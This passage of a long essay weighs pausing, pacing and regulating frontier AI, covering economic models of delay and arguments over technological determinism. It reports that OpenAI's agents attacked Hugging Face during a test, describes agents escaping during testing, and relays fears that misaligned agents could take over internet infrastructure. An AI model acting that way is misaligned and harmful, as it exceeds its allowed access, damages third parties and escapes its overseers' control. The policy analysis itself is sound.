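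The aircraft analogy has weak points. Unlike an aircraft in its hangar, an AI system can do harm before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. A regulator also can't ground a model whose weights are already on the internet, because anyone may have kept a copy. Testing models one at a time could miss gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as institutions come to rely on AI. Amodei's November principles address the first problem by requiring risk assessments before training and internal use as well as before release.

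David Sacks, the former White House adviser, objects on more practical grounds, calling the plan a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He says that the FAA and the drug regulator take years to approve anything, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Amodei can't easily dismiss this, since he himself complains that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the system. He would let several private bodies do the testing under government inspection. That might speed up approval, though testers who compete for customers have a reason to be lenient.

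By autumn Amodei also wanted developers to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

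*Pacing* here means continuing to train models while giving developers enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm the result. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to choosing not to fit a rocket engine that would take it from 65 miles an hour to 10,000.

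Amodei (2026) still opposes a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls it "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe they could not. In June, Anthropic had taken a slightly different position, saying that the world would benefit from having the *option* to slow or temporarily pause (quoted in the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, 2026). The two statements are compatible, since one can want the option to pause without wanting to use it now, but the option is of little use if a pause really is infeasible.

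Mowshowitz makes the most damaging objection, that Amodei asserts AI can be built safely but never shows it, or explains how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong in time to stop. Mowshowitz also points out that the worry about authoritarian states applies only if America or Anthropic pauses alone. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound every relevant country. If he wouldn't, competition isn't his real reason for opposing a pause, and his case depends on AI's benefits and on the claim that it can be built safely.

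Amodei offers part of an argument. He rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of dice with fixed odds, because the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models. This is surely right about today's systems, and Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of their problems. But care can lower the risk and still leave it too high, and a model might outwit even very careful inspectors. Amodei's promise to stop would be more reassuring if he named the test results that would make him do so.

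### Build resilience and leave access open

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from a different forecast, that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. Organisations take much longer to rebuild their work around a new method than researchers take to invent it, and a hospital has good reason to wait until a tool is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more intelligence automatically brings more power over the world. If they are right, people will have time to notice most harms and respond.

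Narayanan and Kapoor object in particular to *nonproliferation*, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences or bans on publishing weights. Such limits become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and they leave everyone dependent on a few companies, so that one security failure does a lot of damage. A model also often lacks information about who is asking. An honest accountant and a fraudster could ask for the same persuasive email about an overdue invoice. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put much of the defence in email filters and in the systems that attackers target.

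*Resilience* means preparing society to absorb and recover from harm instead of trying to keep a dangerous tool out of circulation. It still belongs on the governed path because its supporters also want public rules, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Part of its appeal is that such measures are useful whether AI turns out to be ordinary or extraordinary, while a licensing regime looks like a serious mistake if the danger is small.

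Resilience works best where defenders can keep up with attackers. A software company can often repair a flaw within days, but nobody can immunize eight billion people that fast, and Amodei notes that attackers have a strong advantage in biology. Better hospitals and emergency services would help little against Bostrom's cheap bomb.

The Hugging Face attack is awkward for this position too, since slow adoption gives no protection from agents that escape during testing. Its supporters could reply that the damage was minimal, as Amodei accepts, and that the failure was in fairly ordinary computer security, so the developer needed better security and nobody needed to restrict who may own a model. That reply holds up as long as agents remain worse at breaching security systems than people are at building them.

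### An aim that leaves the future open

Stopping, pacing and resilience are ways to avoid disaster, but they don't specify what kind of future to aim for. The philosopher William MacAskill proposes aiming for what he calls *viatopia* rather than for a utopia, which is a finished picture of the best society. In viatopia, society would be in a position to find its way to a very good future, even though nobody yet knows what that would look like. He thinks it would probably involve a low risk of catastrophe, room for many moral views, careful collective decisions, and a wide range of futures still available.

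A society with this aim would put off choices it can't reverse. It might refuse to let one country or company gain permanent control of superintelligence, however kind the owner's plans sounded, and would treat a confident blueprint from Andreessen or Altman with the same suspicion. It could still cure diseases and get richer in the meantime.

However, keeping options open is not neutral, because it requires the power to stop people who would close them, and waiting harms those who are ill now. A viatopian could support a temporary ban on superintelligence but would find it hard to support an irreversible one.

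### Who controls the controllers

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, called the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's November plan. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. An official could, for example, delay a company that had criticised the president and approve a friendlier one.

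Amodei had partly answered this in June. He would limit the power to block models to the four dangers, base each decision on an outside assessment, and add unspecified protections against favouritism. He also proposed limits on the state's own use of AI. He would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and require those used elsewhere to respond to courts, legislation and senior human overseers. He would stop agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk for surveillance. He would also give anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, a right to AI at least as capable as any the government uses against them.

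Most of these limits apply to soldiers, police and prosecutors, not to the officials who would approve models. For those officials he offers mainly a narrow mandate, which protects less than it seems to, because almost any very capable model could help with a cyberattack. Published test results and a quick appeal to a court would probably offer more protection. The right to equal AI also conflicts with the power to block releases. If an agency blocked a model's public release but kept using it, the defendant would have a weaker model than the government, so the government would have to keep the blocked model out of the case.

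Sacks suspects that the companies would be the ones abusing the controls. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* (2026) reports his claim that Anthropic's lobbyists want the rules to cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Frontier models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, so the rules would also cover start-ups that only adapt a smaller open model. One legitimate reason for a low threshold is that developers keep getting more ability out of the same compute. But a bill meant for frontier models shouldn't need to start at 1% of their compute, unless someone can show that models of that size are dangerous.

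If nobody regulates AI, the companies make these decisions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf accepts Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom but concludes that Amodei shouldn't be the one to manage it. Amodei compares evaluators working inside AI companies to bank supervisors. Karpf replies in an accompanying newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf therefore wants more of the state power that Le Pogam fears. Karpf could be right to distrust the companies and Le Pogam to distrust the state, which is an argument for making companies answer to regulators who themselves answer to courts.

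More is at stake when controls are larger in scale. Bostrom worries that if a bad ideology captured a world government, no rival country would be left to show a better way. He suggests designing surveillance so that several independent parties must agree before it operates. He adds that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in panic, though its builders can't choose who will run it later.

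Rules on AI could stop well short of totalitarian world government. In a discussion under *AI pause will likely backfire*, one participant objected to treating such a government as the alternative to an unworkable pause. He wanted national governments to start by monitoring compute and enforcing existing laws while working towards international rules.

### When caution outlives its reasons

Bostrom says that a complete end to technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe, which he calls "permanent stagnation". Hardly anyone in the AI debate wants that, but a narrower ban could also last much longer than intended. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* lists precedents for both short and lasting pauses. Scientists soon ended their voluntary 1974 halt to research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. But the 1958 moratorium on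 above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963, and nobody knows whether the bans on human cloning will ever end.

A long ban isn't necessarily a mistake. Few people want to resume open-air nuclear tests, for example. AI is a harder case because the lost benefits could be so large, and because a ban can block the research that would justify lifting it. The Superintelligence Statement would lift its ban only after broad scientific agreement, which scientists may never reach if nobody is allowed to build superintelligence.

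Regulators can produce much the same result without any ban. Astral Codex Ten observes that they tend to fail predictably, by preventing good things along with bad ones. Its example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which it says kept the country safe by preventing it from building reactors. That is exaggerated, because reactors already under construction kept opening for years after the commission began work in 1975, and one at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. But the general point is fair, and how much it matters depends on how dangerous AI is. Excessive caution makes very little sense for someone who expects AI to bring mostly spam, but it may be reasonable for someone who fears extinction.

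Supporters of caution can also reply that extinction, unlike a ban, can't be reversed. That is a strong reason to risk an unnecessary ban rather than extinction, but people have to demand a repeal, and patients rarely campaign for a medicine that nobody has invented. Lawmakers could give each restriction an expiry date, so that its supporters have to make the case for it again. Amodei's proposed waiting period before developers may use a new model to improve the next one would end after 60 to 90 days unless an agency extended it, whereas the ban that Casar and Sanders want has no end date.

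## What a year of delay costs and what it buys

A waiting period of 60 to 90 days is short by a regulator's standards, but 10 to 15 million people worldwide die in that time. Even if AI could have saved them all, the wait might be worth it if it made a catastrophe less likely. Several economists have built models that are relevant to this trade-off, and Bostrom has written two papers about it, 23 years apart.

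### The break-even for people now alive

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts the number of deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. That is 0.76% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, but might instead kill everyone. A year's delay would then lead to 62 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Each percentage point by which the delay lowers the risk of extinction saves 82 million lives on average, so the delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers that risk by more than about 0.76 percentage points.

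The threshold is somewhat lower when the risk is high, because some of the people who die waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If *d* is the share of people who die in a year and *q* is the risk that remains after the delay, the delay has to reduce the risk by at least *d*(1 − *q*). With a remaining risk of 50%, that is 0.38 percentage points.

AI probably won't prevent every death. If it prevented half of them, the basic break-even would also be 0.38 points, and if it prevented a tenth, about 0.08. Only deaths that existing models couldn't prevent count as deaths from delay, but slow delivery of new cures doesn't reduce their number. If cures took ten years to reach patients, a year's delay would make it eleven, and roughly another year's worth of people would die.

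Counting years of life instead of lives can also change the break-even. Most people who die are old or already ill. If AI cured their diseases but left ageing alone, it might give each of them ten more years, whereas extinction would take about forty years from the average person. The break-even would then fall to about 0.19 points. If AI also reversed ageing, the old would gain as much as the young, and the break-even would return to 0.76.

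### Counting people who are not yet born

Extinction would also prevent every later birth. If ten people would otherwise live in the future for each person alive now, eleven times as many lives would be lost, and the break-even drops to about 0.07 percentage points. With a hundred future people for each living one, it is 0.0075 percentage points, or about one chance in 13,000.

This calculation treats never being born as a loss equal to dying, an assumption many people reject. A *person-affecting* view, in Bostrom's sense, counts only the interests of people who already exist, while an *impersonal* view also counts people who might exist later. Much of the disagreement about delay comes from the choice between these views, which no discovery about AI will settle.

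Bostrom took the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). While a civilisation waits to develop the technology to settle space, it leaves unused resources that could support an enormous number of lives. But if civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay loses only about a billionth of the total, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth waiting ten million years. As Bostrom now summarises the paper, even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects.

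On this view, the main danger of waiting is that something else destroys civilisation first. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs that danger against the risk from AI. Waiting is worthwhile as long as safety work improves the chance of surviving AI faster than other threats reduce the chance of surviving until it is deployed. If nuclear war and pandemics together carried an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, a year's delay would have to cut AI risk by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, but called any such estimate "very speculative".

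### How much risk extra wealth is worth

AI might make people richer as well as healthier. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% each year that society runs it, but also has a 1% chance of killing everyone that year. Society decides when to switch it off and, if it survives, keeps the gains.

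To compare money with survival, Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's annual consumption. A 1% chance of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society runs the AI. As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to extra consumption. They should stop running the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because a 1% chance of losing everything then cancels the 10% gain.

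How soon they reach that point depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). When a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3. With γ at 1, society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it stops after four and a half years, becomes 57% richer and accepts a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't start running the AI in either case. Jones says he made up the 1% and the 2%.

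Jones's second model calculates the highest one-time risk of extinction at which adopting AI is better than doing without it forever, so he doesn't have to guess the risk. Society makes this choice only once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate may also halve.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
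|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the middle row, infinite wealth justifies only a 7.1% risk because the row assumes that money can't buy much more happiness. On the scale Jones uses, a year of an average American's life is worth 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Someone choosing between today's standard of living forever and a gamble on infinite wealth should therefore accept a risk of at most one in seven. But with the future discounted, ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, so the acceptable risk falls to one in fourteen, or 7.1%.

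Longer lives make a much bigger difference. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, which raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29% with 10% growth and γ at 2. An extra century of life doesn't lose its value the way a tenth car does. So if γ is 2 or more, the abundance that Andreessen and Altman describe is a fairly weak reason to risk extinction, and better medicine is a much stronger one. Poor people might reasonably disagree, because an extra dollar is worth more to them.

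In Jones's model, with infinite consumption and γ at 2, counting the future more heavily lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't change death rates, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves them. The increase seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*, but it depends on the model's assumption that a society that declines AI never gets another chance, so every later generation goes without the longer lives. If the society could wait ten years and then adopt AI, later generations would lose very little.

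Jones accepts that it may be best to delay until safety research has lowered the risk, but he leaves this out of his model. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds the option to pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the table of optimal pauses, and said the corrected code makes a pause worthwhile in some cases.

### Adopting slowly while people learn

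Jones assumes that his planner knows the size of the risk. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a society that doesn't know how dangerous a technology is but can learn over time. The technology makes many sectors of the economy more productive, but people may misuse it. In their model, society should adopt it gradually, typically starting slowly and speeding up.

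As Jones explains the result, delay can be optimal when the costs are partly irreversible. Suppose a new AI system would earn the banks $1 billion a year if it is safe and cost them $5 billion a year if it isn't. There is a 10% chance that it is unsafe, and a year's trial in another industry would show whether it is. Waiting for the trial gives up $0.9 billion of expected earnings. If the banks could remove an unsafe system after a year, waiting would save them an expected $0.5 billion, so they should adopt it now. If they would be stuck with it for twenty years, waiting would save an expected $10 billion, so they should wait.

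The model's oddest result depends on a further assumption, that the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. Faster growth is then a reason to adopt the technology more slowly, because although a technology that improves quickly has more to offer, it can also do more damage once society depends on it. People often cite AI's rapid progress as a reason to adopt it sooner, which would be much more reasonable if the possible damage stayed the same while the benefits grew.

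The assumption that damage rises with productivity is more plausible for some harms than others. A more capable hacking agent can break into more systems, but a chatbot that writes better poems isn't obviously more dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman find that applying one rule to every sector helps when firms ignore part of the damage, but generally isn't enough. That makes sense, since a film studio can drop a faulty system much more easily than an electricity grid operator can.

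All this depends on learning something in time. If a danger appears only when many people use a system, neither a small trial nor a complete halt will reveal it. Years of safe use in banks would also provide little evidence about the fatal first failure that Yudkowsky and Soares expect from superintelligence.

### When growth makes the world safer

Jones's society faces no risk of extinction if it leaves the AI switched off. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that a society may already have dangerous technology, so standing still isn't safe. Suppose it faces a 0.2% annual chance of destroying itself until it develops better defences. Its total chance of disaster is about 9.5% if that takes fifty years, and about 4.9% if it takes twenty-five.

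Growth can also make people willing to pay for more safety, for the same reason that Jones's society eventually switches off the AI. Risk may therefore rise at first as technology becomes more powerful, then fall as a richer society spends more on protection, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high, so up to that rate, faster growth can make a society both richer and safer.

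According to an early draft that Aschenbrenner wrote alone, this fails if a larger economy creates much more danger and each further increase in research achieves much less than the one before. A catastrophe may then be unavoidable in the long run. The model's planner also has to be willing to spend on safety. A participant in a forum discussion of this work, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that fear of conquest can lead countries to spend money on dangerous technology however rich they are. The nuclear arsenals of wealthy countries are a fair example.

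The argument supports growth in general much better than it supports faster work on superintelligence. An earlier version, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), concerns a speed-up that affects all sectors equally, including those that produce safety. A race between AI laboratories could speed up only the dangerous part. Moving faster also shortens people's exposure to a lasting danger, such as existing nuclear weapons, but it doesn't make a one-time danger, such as the first launch of a superintelligence, any safer, and it leaves less time to prepare.

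### Superintelligence as risky surgery

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom switches to the person-affecting view. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive will eventually die. He first assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it at once then gives people more expected years than never launching it if the risk of extinction is below about 97%. If it added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

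These limits compare launching now with *never* launching, so they don't apply to the choice of whether to wait a year. They also treat a risk to everyone as equivalent to certain death for some. A launch certain to kill 97% of people would still pass the test, because the surviving 3% would live for 1,400 years each. Bostrom doesn't recommend such a launch, but the example is a good reason not to read the 97% limit as an acceptable risk.

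His next model allows waiting. Safety work removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying. These are some of the delays that maximise the expected years of life for people now alive:

| Risk at the start | Safety work removes 1% of it a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 6.8 months |
| 20% | none | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
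| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The longest delays come when safety work is effective enough to be worth waiting for but too slow to finish quickly. In one such case, the model's best delay is 9.4 years, and the launch still carries a 19% chance of killing everyone. Caring less about the distant future can also lengthen the best delay. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, a discount of 3% a year raises it from zero to 29 years.

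One of Bostrom's simplifications overstates how many people would die during a short delay. He assumes everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, or an average of 40 years left. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year, more than three times the actual number. The higher rate is more reasonable over several decades, because people now alive will age, but it is too high for next year. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, his formula makes a short wait worthwhile only when the starting risk is above about 19%. With the actual death rate, that threshold falls to about 6%.

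Bostrom then separates the time it takes to build a superintelligence from a pause between building and launching it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In one scenario, the system is five years away, and safety work lowers the risk slowly until then and much faster for about sixteen months afterwards. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If society could also choose when the system arrives, the best policy, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to build it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

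The plan depends on that burst of safety progress, which Bostrom assumes rather than demonstrates. It also places all the AI risk at launch, but the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. If building a superintelligence is itself dangerous, rushing to build one to study it makes much less sense.

Bostrom adds that a pause could backfire. It might come too early and make people less willing to pause later, or it might become permanent. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps forward when it ends. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

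The paper drew sharp replies anyway. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads it as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that besides more years of good health, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. He also thought the surgery comparison left out the patient's own wishes.

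Bostrom replied that he was analysing one moral view, which he doesn't endorse as the whole truth, and that patients can use such an analysis to make up their own minds. He also noted that concern for relatives can favour either delay or speed. A grandmother may want a delay for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want to hurry for hers.

Another participant pointed out that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they might have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of living forever, and if they had lost, nobody alive today would have been born. This is a strong objection to using the person-affecting view alone, and it doesn't require giving future people the enormous weight they have in *Astronomical Waste*, since a parent could refuse a 19% chance of human extinction without caring about the next billion years.

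### How much risk a delay removes

These models differ but have some results in common. For both Jones and Bostrom, the prospect of much longer lives makes large risks look acceptable. The models also favor waiting only when it accomplishes something. In Bostrom's model, if safety work makes no progress, the best choice is to launch at once or never. In Acemoglu and Lensman's, society holds back while it learns about the risks.

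Each model relies on an assumption about how much risk a year's delay would remove. Bostrom tries rates of safety progress from zero to 99% a year because nobody knows the right one. People also disagree about how large the risk is to begin with. By a simple break-even calculation for people now alive, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20% should accept a year's delay if it removes about 3% of that risk, while someone who puts it at 1% should accept the delay only if it removes three-quarters. Two people could therefore agree about the value of life and about how good the safety researchers are, and still disagree about whether to wait.

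Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is a small example. If advanced AI would have prevented all deaths, and the delay held back every life-saving use of it by six weeks, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points to make up for the lives lost. The delay does less harm and less good if rivals carry on. Nobody can estimate the risk of extinction by counting past cases, as engineers do with aircraft engine failures, but Anthropic can report which faults its staff found in those six weeks and whether they fixed them.

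## Whether a society can choose which technologies it gets

Knowing how long to delay AI is useful only if someone can delay it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate every job in the economy, think that nobody can hold AI back for long. In *The future of AI is already written*, they compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way. They expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses now, which is a strong form of technological determinism.

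### A tree that inventors discover

Barnett and his co-founders picture technology as a tree in which each invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope, for example, before people had learned to grind lenses. Sid Meier's computer game *Civilization* made this "tech tree" famous. According to Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*, Meier reportedly made the first version after only cursory research and meant to make the "real" one later. Inventions do depend on earlier ones, but it is much less obvious that people have to make them in a fixed order.

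The main evidence that a society cannot choose its technologies is that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found a way to extract aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on 14 February 1876. Kelly (2010) quotes a claim that at least six men independently applied electricity to the railway, and suggests that if history ran again, the same inventions might appear in a similar order.

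Societies with no contact also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility, although their civilisation had developed separately from Europe's for more than 10,000 years.

These examples show that an invention rarely depends on one inventor. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult, so we can learn little from their success about what happens when a government tries to hold a technology back.

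Simultaneous invention is also weaker evidence about timing than it seems. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared inventors to 1,000 people who each reach blindly for one of 1,000 apples. The share of apples that attract exactly *k* hands is about e⁻¹/*k*!, so about 264 apples attract two or more hands, while about 368 attract none and stay on the tree until somebody reaches again. Price found that this model roughly matched the record of double and triple discoveries. Simultaneous invention can therefore be common even while many possible inventions remain unmade for a long time.

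Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. That gap of about two years is short by historical standards, which may worry people who think safety researchers could use another two years.

*Are Technologies Inevitable* treats the question as one of path dependence, meaning how much the starting point affects where people end up. An early choice can have lasting effects if path dependence is strong, but if it is weak, people end up in much the same place whatever they choose first, and policies meant to redirect invention can change less.

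### Why Mechanize expects full automation

Barnett and his co-founders add an economic argument. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They think the same is true of almost every job. They conclude that AI that replaces workers will eventually outcompete AI that helps them, and that any country that refuses to let AI replace workers will fall far behind.

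Some people who doubt that societies can choose their technologies acknowledge that nuclear power and human cloning have been held back. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and dams do the same job for a similar price, and that cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country much of an advantage. They think technologies with no substitute are a better test. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to prevent it. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored the printing press but couldn't stop Protestantism. Smugglers took British machine designs abroad despite an export ban. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict strong encryption, but its efforts collapsed within five years.

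Nuclear weapons are a mixed example. Some governments built them, but far fewer than could have. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Only nine have them now, and the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000.

Barnett and colleagues accept that it may be possible to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use, and deny only that humanity can forgo it entirely. This is a large concession, because most supporters of the governed path want delay or regulation, and would be glad to have advanced AI eventually if it were safe.

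### How competition narrows the choice

A society may adopt a technology that most of its members would rather do without. In 2015, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works at Google DeepMind, proposed a mechanism for this called *military–economic adaptationism*. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he accepted the old saying that technology merely opens a door, but added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Any group can ignore a new technology at first, but once one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose resources to that group.

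The pressure to adopt a technology depends on how large an advantage it gives. Suppose countries with 1% of the world economy adopt a technology that makes them grow faster than the rest by *s* a year. The ratio of their output to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and grows exponentially at the rate *s*, so they reach half of the world economy after ln(99)/*s* years. If *s* is one percentage point, that takes about 460 years, and a society that dislikes the technology can ignore it for generations. If *s* is ten points, it takes 46 years, and a decisive weapon could let the countries that adopt it defeat the rest in weeks.

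Adopters must also be able to use their advantage against non-adopters, for example by conquering them or taking their markets. The pressure to adopt disappears if an agreement binds every serious rival and each can check that the others are complying. Dafoe also thinks that competition may determine the broad course of societies over a century while leaving engineers and governments plenty of choice about a particular machine in a particular decade.

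Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese armies soon used them in huge numbers. The Tokugawa shoguns then ended the civil wars and kept most foreigners out, and for over two centuries Japanese gunsmiths hardly improved their weapons. Historians disagree about how far the shoguns meant to give up guns, but without a strong rival nearby, Japan could safely fall behind. In July 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry steamed into Edo Bay, and twenty years later Japan was conscripting a modern army.

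Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that leaders speed up the adoption of new technology because they fear attack or coercion by other countries. They find that over two centuries, countries adopted technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. This supports Dafoe's mechanism, but it also means that the pressure to adopt varies with international politics, so a government that makes its rivals less afraid can gain some room to choose.

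### Replies to the determinists

In *Technocalvinism*, published in October 2025, the entrepreneur Luke Drago answered Mechanize point by point. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. Drago accepts that inventions depend on earlier ones but denies that this fixes what people do with them. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never built carts, even though they had long, well-made roads. Greek craftsmen built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two millennia.

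A determinist can answer that Mexico did eventually adopt the wheel. Drago objects that a theory with no time limit is unfalsifiable, because any missing technology might still arrive. He also accuses Mechanize of judging a technology's importance by whether it was adopted, so that any technology people held back is assumed not to have offered a decisive advantage. Determinists could easily repair the theory by stating in advance how large an advantage a technology must offer and how soon rivals will adopt it.

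 It would then make predictions that could fail.

Drago's strongest examples are of people speeding up a technology's development. The Apollo programme put astronauts on the Moon long before any market would have paid for it. Subsidies supported solar power until it could compete. OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return. These efforts changed when a technology arrived and, in the case of energy, which one people used. They don't show that anyone can permanently prevent a profitable technology.

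Drago also finds it odd that a company should recruit engineers to bring about the inevitable. Barnett and his co-founders answer that people can hasten full automation and that its benefits make this worthwhile. But if a few engineers can hasten it, they can also delay it by working on something else. Drago notes that Meta reportedly raised an offer to a single researcher from $1 billion to $1.5 billion, which suggests that very few people can do this work. He has his own reasons to recruit them, because his company, Workshop Labs, builds AI meant to help individuals compete with automation. He admits that he can't guarantee this kind of AI will keep up.

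Jan Kulveit thinks Mechanize is wrong to treat humanity's capacity to act together as fixed. He concedes that humanity is not very coordinated today, but thinks it could become so, and that a civilisation that acted deliberately could choose which technologies to develop. He sees a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who make human labour worthless. He has a point that the capacity to coordinate can grow, since governments in 1925 had no satellites to watch each other with and no standing bodies of scientists to advise them on shared dangers. But international cooperation has gone backwards at times, and Kulveit gives no reason to expect it to improve faster than AI does.

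Keller, the blogger behind *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts a good deal of determinism. Societies that farmed with ploughs, which reward physical strength, became more patriarchal than those that farmed with hoes. Keller has a similar worry about AI, that a government that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to treat them well. But even when a change is inevitable, how it happens can matter enormously. Keller argues that Britain was bound to lose its empire, yet Canada and Australia separated from it slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Keller also thinks delay does harm, and expects efforts to block self-driving cars to cause many deaths.

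### Four meanings of "inevitable"

People who call a technology inevitable may mean that someone will invent it, that it will arrive at about a certain time, that it will take a certain form, or that nearly everyone will end up using it. Simultaneous invention is good evidence for the first claim but poor evidence for the others. Dafoe's mechanism mainly concerns the last claim, about use. Mechanize's claim that AI will replace workers instead of assisting them is about form, and it relies more on the example of the cleaning robots than on history. Four technologies that people have tried to restrain show how differently these claims can turn out.

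### Chemicals that destroy ozone

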